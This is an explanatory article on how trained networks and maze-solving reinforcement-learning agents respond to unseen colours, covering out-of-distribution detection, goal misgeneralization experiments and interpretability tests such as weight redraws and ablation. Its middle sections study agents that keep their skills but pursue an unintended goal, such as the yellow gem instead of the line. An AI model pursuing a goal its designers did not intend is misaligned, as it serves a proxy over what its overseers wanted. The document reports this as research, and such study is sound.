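In 2021 Sun, Guo and Li introduced ReAct, which makes unfamiliar images easier to detect by applying a fixed cap to the outputs of the last layer before the class scores. They had observed that average activity across this layer's units was fairly even for familiar images but more uneven for unfamiliar ones, with some very high values. The cap is high enough to leave most activity on familiar images unchanged, so it lowers the scores of unfamiliar images more. Sun and colleagues linked the high values partly to batch normalisation, whose recorded averages and spreads do not fit unfamiliar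 images.

DICE, which Sun and Li introduced in 2022, removes connections instead. For each connection from a unit to a class score, it multiplies the weight by the unit's average output on training images and keeps only the connections with the largest products. The others contribute little on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones their units may become much more active and add noise to the scores. Removing these connections also improved detection of unfamiliar images.

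Suppose 100 weakly used units each have a weight of 0.01 into the score for "dog" and normally output 0.5, so together they add 0.5 to the score. If an unfamiliar image raises each output to 5, they add 5, which could be enough to make "dog" the most confident answer. ReAct limits each unit's output, so a limit of 1 would reduce their contribution to 1, while DICE would reduce it to zero by removing the connections.

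Both methods fit the idea that units with little influence on familiar images can gain influence on unfamiliar ones. Neither method requires those units to have random weights, since a well-trained unit can also respond too strongly to an unfamiliar image. The correction can also improve detection of unfamiliar images without helping the network classify them correctly. The network may become less confident that an unfamiliar object is a dog but still have no class that fits the object.

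## What do trained agents do when they meet new colours?

Unlike a classifier, which outputs a label, an agent responds to an unseen colour with an action, such as a step to the left, which changes the next image it receives. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they receive a numerical reward when they succeed, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely. An agent that meets an unfamiliar colour may get stuck or wander about, but it may also go straight to the wrong object.

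*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is about the second outcome. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained one agent on Procgen Maze, a game in which a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes of 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. A convolutional network received the screen as an image and chose each move. Each training maze had a yellow diagonal line at a random place, and the agent earned a reward only by reaching it. After training, they tested the agent in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102 that excluded cases where the red line blocked the way.

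Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. The goal in training was always a yellow line, so a rule based on either colour or shape would have earned the full reward. Retrained classifiers are underspecified in the same way, but here the network's output determines an agent's actions.

The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is following fixed rules about what to do beside a wall, an empty square and so on. Averaging over many possible goals and many possible sets of rules gives two probabilities for the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

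p(τ, given some goal) > p(τ, given some fixed rules)

They calculated both for paths they had constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings, so they judged the maze agent informally from its behaviour.

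Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found a problem with the test images. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the network receives a 64 × 64 copy, in which a square of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking the image erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

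By a rough calculation, an agent with no preference for either object that goes to whichever one is visible would still choose the gem in 65% of mazes, if the objects vanish independently. The observed 89% is well above that, so colour probably played a part, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The yellow line must often have vanished during training too, so the agent may also have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall.

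### A simpler maze and a hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove these problems. Every maze had 5 × 5 squares, which kept both objects visible. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in the eight pure colours, whose red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test games.

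Most experiments used 100 agents, each trained with a different random seed and tested on the same 1,000 new mazes. The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so a difference between two agents shows an effect of chance in training, but not necessarily of the initialisation.

An agent's "preference" is the share of test mazes in which it reaches one object before the other. A share of 100% is unrealistic even for an agent that ignores the second object, because it may step on that object by accident. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. The researchers therefore count 80% as a full preference.

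Capability was measured as the average number of moves an agent needed to reach an object. Trained agents needed about 4 moves in familiar conditions, while an agent that moved at random needed 96. The average can mislead because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes may have an average of 200 moves but a median of 4. Such cases were reportedly rare.

### Red, green and blue lines

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem and a few had no preference, much as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, mostly without losing capability. For example, the agent with seed 3016 went for the green line and the agent with seed 3472 went for the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost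 much of their capability.

A person would call red and green equally different from yellow, yet one line attracted many agents and the other did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly distributed over the three planes. This could make the yellow line easier to detect in one plane than in another.

To check, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a yellow line appears only in the red and green planes and looks the same in both. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

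A simple model shows how such a split could arise. Suppose an agent goes to the object with the highest score, where red in the object adds r, green adds g, and being a line adds s. A yellow line then scores r + g + s. Training needs that total to be high, but it does not determine how much comes from r and how much from g. Here are four agents for which r + g = 1:

| r, g and s | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
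|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The first agent appears to respond to shape when the line is green and to colour when the line is red. The agent applies the same rule in both tests, but the red line has no signal in the colour plane the agent mostly relies on.

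The model also implies that agents that prefer the green line to the red one should tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents and found an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75). Reliance on one colour plane therefore explains a good part of the behaviour, but they had expected a closer fit. One exception, Agent-8894 (named after its seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The fourth agent in the table has the same order of preferences because its bonus for lines is larger than the contribution of either colour.

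The difference between r and g could be left over from the initial weights, which would fit the even split between red and green. This happens when two planes are identical in every training image, but here they probably were not. Agents that preferred the red line lost some capability in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls or the mouse caused this difference.

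The blue line is harder to interpret. On a black background it appears only in the blue plane, where the goal never appeared during training. If that plane had no effect on the network, the blue line would be invisible and the agent could walk to the yellow gem undisturbed. Some agents did lose capability, and the loss was greater than with textured backgrounds. The blue line may have disturbed them, or they may have depended on the shape of a line and failed to recognise the gem as a goal once no line was left in the red and green planes. Testing the same agents with a gem and no visible line would distinguish these explanations.

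### Five hundred agents and a white line

A white line on black appears in all three planes, so a network can learn to detect it in even more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on this task, tested each with 11 pairs of objects, and searched the results for unusual agents.

Agent-439 was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-plane colour (red, green or blue), but strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, even though they had trained on white. They seem to have ignored the blue plane, the only plane in which the two lines differ.

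A search through 22 measurements for each of 512 agents is bound to find extremes. But sampling error in the tests is too small to explain the large ones, because a share measured over 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe one agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, with all the shares between 45% and 50%, but they dismiss this as a likely statistical artefact.

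These agents show that strange preferences do not require a blank colour plane. The line provided a training signal in all three planes, so training also changed the first-layer weights for blue. But because the planes were identical, training did not change the differences between their weight slices. There are two independent differences with three planes, compared with one for two planes. The variety among the 512 agents could come from these untrained differences, but it could equally come from differences in later layers or in the training mazes.

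Only Agent-439 showed its particular preference. In the simple model, a white gem scores r + g + b and a yellow line scores r + g + s, where r, g and b are the contributions of red, green and blue, and s is the contribution of being a line. An agent should prefer the gem whenever b is larger than s. Almost no capable agent strongly preferred the gem, so in most of them being a line probably contributed more than the blue plane did.

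Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, report a similar difficulty in another simple environment. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment influence the choice. If so, a preference measured in one set of mazes may not hold in mazes that look slightly different.

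### Agents that trained only on red

The clearest puzzle comes from 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red plane, so the agents had no other plane to learn it from, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red plane, but about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they cannot explain this.

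Agent-1983 had never earned a reward for reaching anything blue, yet it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. It also capably pursued the blue line when the alternative was a green line.

Leftover random weights are an obvious possible explanation for how the agents respond to new colours. If the green channel was blank in training, the green part of a yellow line passes through untrained weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the settings of Langosco and colleagues, who used Adam and list no weight decay, so nothing would have shrunk these weights.

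In the simple model, the red gem now scores r and the yellow line scores r + s + G, where G is the random contribution of the green plane. The agent chooses the line if s + G is positive. If G is as likely to be negative as positive, the share of agents that choose the line depends on how large the bonus s is compared with the standard deviation of G:

| Bonus for lines, in standard deviations of G | Agents that choose the yellow line |
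|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 84% |

A roughly even split therefore requires the random contribution to be much larger than the bonus for being a line. That is possible, but shape seems to have mattered a good deal in the white-line agents, which is some evidence against it. This evidence is not decisive, because those agents were trained on a different goal.

Agent-1983's behaviour depends more on chance. The match between a 3 × 3 filter's nine random blue weights and its nine trained red weights can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the patterns match exactly and −1 if they are opposite. Over seeds, this cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one third. For a first layer with 16 such filters, the average cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.08. A typical network's response to a blue line would therefore contain a faint copy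 of its response to a red line, with a positive or negative sign, among a lot of unrelated activity. In a few networks the copy would be stronger or the later layers would amplify it, so on this account one blue-seeking agent in 100 is not surprising.

Random weights could contribute to capable behaviour just by affecting which object the network treats as the goal, because the trained weights could then handle the navigation. The post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an experiment in Heist, another Procgen game, using a maze with four arms and a different object in each. Adding the same constant to every activation in one layer was enough to redirect the agent to a different object, although it had not been trained to respond to such a shift. An unfamiliar colour that raises or lowers a layer's activity might have a similar effect, but the experiment changed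 the activations directly and did not use new colours.

### Walls, mice and other explanations

The leftover-weights explanation assumes that the green and blue planes were blank during training, but the walls and the mouse may have contained green and blue. Each object's colour trains the first-layer filters along one direction in the three-dimensional space of red, green and blue. The red line supplies one direction, and if the walls are brown and the mouse is grey, for example, they supply two more. Together, these three colours can cover the whole space, which would leave no colour direction untrained in the first layer, although a direction supplied only by the small mouse would probably train slowly.

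If the walls and the mouse were both grey, the only untrained direction would be the difference between green and blue. A random response along that direction has opposite signs for green and blue lines, so if it draws an agent towards blue, it would drive the agent away from green. Agent-1983 behaved roughly like that, but it is only one agent, and the match depends on the assumption that the walls and mouse were grey.

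Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention a competing possibility, that the networks may have treated green and blue lines as walls. When the red-line agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, some preferred the red line in more than 80% of mazes. They therefore stepped on the other line less often than agents stepped on an invisible object, which suggests that they avoided it. Treating the lines as walls would be a trained response, and it would require the walls to resemble the lines in some respect, such as containing green and blue. This explanation therefore requires signal in the same planes that must be blank for the leftover-weights explanation to hold.

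For the yellow line, the idea is that its red component attracts the agent, its green component repels it, and the balance differs between seeds. Random weights could also produce some avoidance, because the contribution G is negative in about half the networks. Avoidance of green and blue in nearly all seeds would favour the wall explanation, while a mix of avoidance and attraction across seeds would favour random weights.

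The red plane alone could also explain the even split. Every goal in training was a red line, so agents could have learned to seek either diagonal stripes or any patch of red. Agents that seek stripes would go to the yellow line, while those that seek red might go to the gem if it contains more red pixels. In that case the green plane would have no effect, and an agent would choose between a yellow line and a red gem just as it chooses between a red line and a red gem. If the same agent preferred the red line to the gem but not the yellow line, the green plane must have changed its choice.

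The grey-background experiments do not settle the matter either. Grey puts signal in all three planes, so a red or yellow line is visible in each as a bright or dark line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on each colour in this setting, and the difference between red and green lines disappeared, as they had expected. But the agents lost capability much more than on black backgrounds. If blank planes were the main source of strange behaviour, one might have expected less loss.

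Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested behaviour but did not inspect any weights, so leftover random weights are a possible but unproven cause of the even split and of Agent-1983's behaviour. A simple first step would be to check whether the green and blue planes of the training images contain anything besides zeros.

### Two hundred and ninety-eight agents and an unseen green

A larger set of maze experiments, released in May 2026, gave more orderly results. The researchers trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes with black walls. Each goal was an object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. In some cases, the maze also contained a second object that earned no reward.

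For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent faced all of them. Green appears in 123 of these pairs.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Every object receives a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

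1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that leads another by 200 points, for instance, has a 76% probability of being chosen. The scores can fit well only if the agent's choices are consistent, because a single number per object cannot represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were correct.

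This shows that the agents had coherent preferences even among objects they had never encountered, but training may not have produced all of those preferences. An agent whose random weights happen to respond strongly to green will favour green objects consistently, so its ranking could be coherent and still change with another random seed.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. The researchers fitted a model in which training on one object also raises or lowers the value of others, depending on how similar their features are. The model's estimate of a feature's own strength was 8.9 for the cross and 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, compared with 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red. The diamond was an exception, at 3.5. Black, the colour of the walls, was only 1.6.

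We can use the published similarities to work out what the model predicts for a new colour. If all values start at zero, an object's value after training on a goal, as a fraction of the goal's own value, is

(sum of similarities between the object's features and the goal's) / (the same sum for the goal with itself)

For an agent trained on a red cross, a green cross has 67% of the goal's value and a red ring has 25%, so the agent should favour the familiar shape in an unseen colour. For an agent trained on a red diamond, a green diamond has 39% and a red ring has 47%, so the agent should slightly favour the familiar colour. The researchers observed preferences consistent with these values. The red-cross agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects in general, whereas the red-diamond agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

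In the appendices, green has a similarity of −0.70 to red, −0.30 to blue and +0.50 to black, so training on a red or blue goal tends to lower the value of green a little and training on a black goal tends to raise it. Red and blue also have a negative similarity to each other (−0.48) and a positive similarity to black, so on average the unseen colour seems to behave much like the familiar ones.

That average could hide large differences between agents. If random weights attracted half the agents to green and repelled the other half, the two effects would largely cancel in the fitted similarities. Repeating the training with new seeds would reveal this, but the researchers trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many related combinations of goals serve a similar purpose. These combinations help estimate general tendencies, but they do not measure how differently two agents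 with the same goal and different seeds would respond to green.

The model's errors give a rough idea of how large the effect of the seed could be. Error here means how far the predicted choices differ from the observed ones. It is 0.368 for a uniform guess, 0.151 for the model, which uses only an agent's training history, and 0.092 for scores fitted separately to each agent. Training history therefore accounts for almost four fifths of the possible improvement over a uniform guess. The remaining fifth could include effects of the seed, but also mistakes in the model and the advantage of fitting thousands of separate scores. The errors are averaged over all pairs, so the effect of the seed could be larger for green objects alone.

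### What could account for the contrast

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the same goal and measured how they differed, so the effects of the seed stood out. The 2026 experiments varied the goal and used one seed for each agent, which brings out the effects of training history. The results are compatible because a group of agents can have coherent individual preferences, a common tendency to favour shape, and a few members that chase an unrewarded colour.

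The colour of the floor may matter just as much. The floor in the 2026 mazes cannot have been black, because the black walls and objects had to stand out from it. If it was white, it filled all three colour planes with signal throughout training. A green object on a white floor is a dark shape in the red and blue planes and is invisible in the green plane. The networks had trained on dark shapes in the red and blue planes, since black walls are dark in all three. Green would then have been a new mixture of familiar planes rather than a signal in a blank one, and the explanation based on wholly untrained colour slices would hardly apply. This would also help explain why green was more similar to black than to red or blue, because green shares two dark planes with black but only one with each of the others.

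Blue, like green, was an unseen goal colour for an agent that had trained only on a red cross. Unlike green, though, blue had appeared in other agents' training, so the fitted model could learn about it from them.

How much shape matters relative to colour depends on which shapes are tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared only lines and gems, while the 2026 experiments compared six shapes whose strengths ranged from 1.4 for the hollow diamond to 8.9 for the cross. An experimenter who had used only diamonds might have concluded that colour usually matters more than shape. The agents' networks also differed. The 2026 agents had first-layer filters of 8 × 8 pixels, which cover a quarter of a 16 × 16 object, and larger filters may make it easier to learn a whole shape.

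The 2026 experiments also treated failure differently, counting reaching neither object as an outcome with its own place in the ranking. The agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, though agents trained with more colours and shapes pursued more objects. So an agent that "prefers" a green ring to a blue circle may seldom reach either one, and may reach the ring only a little more often.

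## How can we test whether a response was learned or left over from initialisation?

Suppose the red-shapes network receives a blue circle and answers "square". We can use a thought experiment to see what we can learn about this answer from the available tests. Suppose the same small network is trained on slightly different images each time, so that it gives the answer for a different reason.

- Untrained weight: the training images contain only red and black. A unit that responds well to red squares has a random blue slice, which happens to respond to the blue circle.
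- Silent unit: the images are the same, but the response comes from a unit that was off on all of them.
- Redundant cue: every training square also has a blue dot in the middle. The network has one unit for corners and one for blue, and either of them is enough for it to answer "square".
- Learned feature: the squares have blue dots here too, but some shapes are so blurred that only the dot tells a square from a circle. The network therefore had to learn that blue means "square".

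The easiest check is whether the blue channel of the training images is zero everywhere after normalisation. If it is, we can rule out both explanations that involve blue dots.

### Ranges and colour sweeps

We pass all the training images through the network and store each unit's lowest and highest pre-activation. We don't store outputs because they would hide how far below zero a silent unit stays. We then pass the blue circle through and list the units whose pre-activations fall outside their recorded range. This test easily catches a silent unit that fires, but it can miss a trained unit with a random blue slice, because an output of 0.6 on blue looks ordinary if the unit's outputs on red shapes ran from 0 to 0.9.

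Recorded ranges also give false alarms. If a new image is of the same kind as the N recorded ones, each unit has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding its previous maximum. With 1,000 recorded images and 4,000 units, an ordinary red shape will push about four units above their range and four below it. A fair test therefore also needs red shapes that were not among the recorded images.

In a colour sweep, we raise the blue value in small steps while keeping the shape and position fixed. If a first-layer unit's blue-channel weights are random, its pre-activation rises or falls linearly with the blue value, and the unit may switch on only above a threshold. Trained weights can produce the same pattern, so the sweep shows the intensity at which a response begins but not whether training produced it.

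The starting point of the sweep also matters. If we start from a black image, the network never receives the red signal it learned to use. If we start from a red circle and add blue until it is magenta, the learned signal remains, and random weights may be too weak to change the answer, so a network can pass this sweep and fail the first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only pure colours at full intensity, so their maze tests could not reveal thresholds.

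### Comparing and redrawing weights

If we have the initial weights, or can regenerate them from the seed, we can plot each final weight against its initial value. Untrained weights lie on a straight line through the origin. The slope is 1 without weight decay, and with weight decay it is the fraction of the initial value that remains. In the networks trained only on red and black, all the blue weights lie on this line.

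Such a plot can miss random differences between weights that moved together, and it also picks out random weights that later layers have adapted to. Weights can also move a long way without mattering much. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) tested this by resetting only one layer of a trained network to its initial values and measuring performance without retraining. According to *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), these tests showed that the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot in training, yet the networks tolerated the reset. The tests measured performance only on the task the networks had trained for, so a reset layer could still respond differently to unfamiliar images.

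*Are All Layers Created Equal?* also describes replacing a layer's weights with newly drawn random ones. For an unseen colour, we can redraw only the weights we suspect are left over from initialisation. In the red-shapes network, these are all the blue slices. If the blue plane was zero throughout training, the scores on red shapes must stay exactly the same, because the new weights are also multiplied by zero. If those scores change at all, the training images contained some blue.

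For a blank plane, a redraw gives exactly the network that training would have produced from other initial blue weights, because these weights never affected the training of the rest. We can therefore create thousands of alternative networks in the time it takes to train one. For the earlier two-unit network, with Kaiming weights and biases of −0.1, about 35% of redraws would classify a fully blue shape as a square, 35% would classify it as a circle, and 30% would give a score of zero. If 95% of redraws gave the same classification instead, the trained weights would have to be the cause, perhaps through a bias in a later layer that favours one class.

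Some details can spoil the test. If weight decay has shrunk the old weights, the new ones need the same shrinkage, or the redraw will exaggerate their influence. If normalisation gives the blank plane a value c other than zero, new weights also change the filter's sum on red shapes:

change on red shapes = c × (new sum of the blue slice − old sum)

Subtracting this amount from the bias restores the old scores, except near the image border. However, part of the slice's sum is learned in this case, and a full redraw discards that part too. If two planes were identical throughout training, only the difference between their slices is untrained. We can redraw this difference by adding random numbers to one slice and subtracting the same numbers from the other.

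### Retraining with many seeds

Retraining is the most direct way to find out whether a response depends on chance, but it usually changes several things at once, such as the initial weights in every layer, the order of the images or, in the maze experiments, the mazes. Isolating the effect of the initial weights requires separate seeds for the weights and the data.

If the response to the blue circle varies between seeds, the cause may be untrained weights or redundant cues that different networks weight differently. If the response is the same for every seed, the training data may have required it, or one cue may have been strong enough to determine it in every network.

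Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. Agent-439's preference was unique among 512 agents. If a preference like this appears on average once in 512 runs, a set of 100 runs has an 82% chance of missing it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network may no longer hold after retraining with another seed. Their warning also applies to the other tests in this section, because each examines a single trained network or close copies of it.

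### Shuffling channels

Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, tested for redundant units by exchanging their outputs between images. They trained LeNet-5, a small network with 6 channels in its first layer and 16 in its second, on handwritten digits, along with a version that had ten times as many weights in each layer. They shuffled the output of one first-layer channel at a time among 256 test images, so each image received that channel's values from another image but kept its own values in the other channels. They then measured how much the second layer's output and the network's accuracy changed.

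Shuffling any one channel in the larger network hardly reduced accuracy, and for many channels it also changed the second layer's output little. The small network was more sensitive, both to shuffling and to scrambling the pixels within a channel. Sathish and Sheet conclude that the larger network has more redundancy, but part of the difference follows from its width. Each of its channels supplies a smaller share of the next layer's input, so replacing one would have less effect even if no two channels carried the same information.

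Shuffling a channel's values has an advantage over setting them to zero because the next layer received similar values during training. But the images also resembled those used in training, so the results may not apply to a new colour. A second test in the same paper avoids this problem by using an artificial input, a single bright point, and comparing the patterns that different filters produce. More of these patterns were nearly alike in the larger network.

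The single-point test could be useful for colour images. A bright point in the blue plane alone makes each first-layer filter reproduce its blue slice, before the bias and ReLU, so the test would expose units that match only in their red slices. Sathish and Sheet used greyscale digits and did not try this.

### Zero is not always neutral

The result of ablating a unit depends on what replaces its output. Consider the network with redundant cues. Let A be 1 if there are corners and B be 1 if there is blue, and let the network compute

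score = A + B − 0.5

where a positive score means "square". Half the training images are squares with A = B = 1 and half are circles with A = B = 0. These are the results of replacing B on those images:

| Replacement for B | Score on squares | Score on circles |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Its average, 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Its value on a random training image | +0.5 or +1.5 | −0.5 or +0.5 |

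Setting B's output to zero leaves every label correct, so B looks superfluous. Replacing it with its average leaves the network unable to classify circles, and replacing it with random values makes the network mislabel half of them. On a blue circle, B alone produces the answer "square", so zeroing it changes the answer. A unit can therefore determine the response to a new image even if zeroing it makes no difference on the training images.

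*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares replacements of these kinds and adds another, a constant chosen to keep the network's error as low as possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more of a language model had to be kept to maintain its performance when the removed parts were replaced with zeros instead of averages. The paper suggests that this is because zeros give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

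Zero is the right replacement for a silent unit's output, because the next layer has never received anything else from it. But the next layer has never received zero from a unit that always outputs the same positive number. Evci therefore replaces each unit's output with its average and adds up the absolute changes in the loss over a set of images. Without absolute values, a unit that lowers the loss by 0.2 on half the images and raises it by 0.2 on the rest would appear to have no effect. Evci also found that scores for single weights poorly predict the effect of removing a group of them, and that these predictions got worse during training.

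### A trained channel that misled a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it but often goes to the top right corner instead.

A later analysis of this agent compared two mazes that differ in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two. Its outputs summed to about 36 when the path led up, and to at most 10.4 in rotated versions where the path led in another direction.

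The next comparison used mazes of 25 × 25 squares in which the sum was above 30 and the mouse stood where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. When the cheese was in its usual area, it was almost always up from the mouse, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes, although the cheese usually lay in the other direction.

To test whether the channel caused this, the researcher set its output to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Success rose from 40% to 52%. The modified agent found the cheese in 15.7% of mazes where the original had failed, and failed in 3.5% where the original had succeeded. (The published shares add up to only 98%, but the small discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.)

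During training, channel 121 reliably indicated the way to the cheese in familiar mazes, and later layers used it. So a unit's weights may have been learned even if removing the unit improves behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Here the position of the cheese was unfamiliar, but the same caution applies to a new colour.

Zero was a reasonable replacement for channel 121, whose output is often close to zero, but it would have been a poor one for channel 7 in the same layer, whose values lie between about 20 and 55. Suppose a unit in the next layer has the pre-activation 9 − 0.5u, where u is the value of channel 7. For u between 20 and 55, this is −1 or lower, so the unit is inactive. If we set u to zero, the pre-activation becomes 9 and the unit switches on. We would then attribute the change in behaviour to the loss of channel 7, when the ablation had activated another unit.

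*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) avoids unfamiliar values by replacing those in channels that track the cheese's location with values from other mazes. As a control, it also uses values from mazes with the cheese in the same place. When the values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually steered towards the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

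### When the test itself activates silent units

Values that are each familiar can still form an unfamiliar combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. There are two possible inputs from each class, and the third unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B inputs, a common way to test what a layer represents, makes both of their scores positive, as intended. But for one of these inputs, the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive for real members of class A.

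Such an intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network still answers A when another input is below 0.75, but switches to a third class above that. Grant and colleagues recommend checking which ReLU units an intervention switches on and repeating the test in different contexts.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well this problem can be detected. They added artificial units to four language models and set each unit's threshold above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. They then altered the models' internal values in various ways to change the answer, and switched the added units off to find out which of the successful changes had depended on them.

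Their detection method combines recorded ranges with ablation. It forces every later unit to stay within the range it showed on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. It then calculates

lost share = (margin before − margin after) / typical margin

where the margin is the lead of the chosen answer over the alternative, and negative results count as zero. A large lost share means that the answer depended on activity outside the familiar range.

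They measured accuracy as the chance that the method ranks a success that depended on the added units above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results:

| What the method examines | Added units push single units out of range | Only the combination is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| All later units, held within their ranges | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Distance of the altered values from ordinary ones | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

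The distance measure was often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes could alter the answer through the added units, whereas genuine successes often needed larger changes. They also tried restricting only units that are almost never active. This worked when the added units acted directly on the output, but scored only 0.51 to 0.77 when the added units acted through normally active units.

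In the unmodified models, standard interventions seldom relied on activity outside the familiar range. At most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical margin. However, the method would have missed most cases in which only the combination was unfamiliar, because with added units it caught at most 2.6% of those at this threshold, compared with 80% to 94% of the others.

We could apply the same method to the blue circle by holding every unit within its range on red squares and checking whether the answer is still "square". This would keep a unit that is silent on red squares at zero, but it would not affect a random blue response that fell within the familiar range. Liu and Chen worked with language models, so we don't know how accurate the method is for colours in convolutional networks. They also warn that later layers may compensate for the restriction, which can make the answer seem more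 dependent on unfamiliar activity than it is.

### Expected results for the blue circle

The table gives the results we should expect for the imagined networks. "The unit" is the unit whose output leads to the answer "square" when the input is the blue circle.

| Test | Untrained weight | Silent unit | Redundant cue | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the blue plane of the training images | Blank | Blank | Dots on squares | Dots on squares |
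| Record the unit's range | Active on red squares, may stay in range on blue | Always off, then fires on blue | Active on squares, always together with the corner unit | Active on squares, sometimes without the corner unit |
| Raise the blue value | Response grows at a rate that depends on the seed | No response below a threshold | Score moves towards "square" | Score moves towards "square" |
| Shuffle the unit's output among training images | More errors | No change at all | Some circles become "square" | Errors on circles and on blurred squares |
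| Compare with the initial weights | Blue slice unchanged, red slice changed | Blue slice unchanged | Blue slice changed | Blue slice changed |
| Redraw the blue slices | Only answers to blue shapes change | Only answers to blue shapes change | Scores of training squares change, labels mostly survive | Some blurred squares become "circle" |
| Retrain with many seeds | Answers vary | Answers vary | Answers vary, unless one cue is much stronger | Nearly always "square" |
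| Set the unit to zero | Answers to red and blue shapes change | Only answers to blue shapes change | Only answers to blue shapes change | Blurred squares and blue shapes change |

Redrawing the blue slices separates the networks trained with a blank blue plane from those trained on dots, but it cannot distinguish a silent unit from an active one with random blue weights. Setting the unit to zero does distinguish these two cases. Zeroing gives the same result whether a unit is silent or redundant, but the recorded ranges show which it is.

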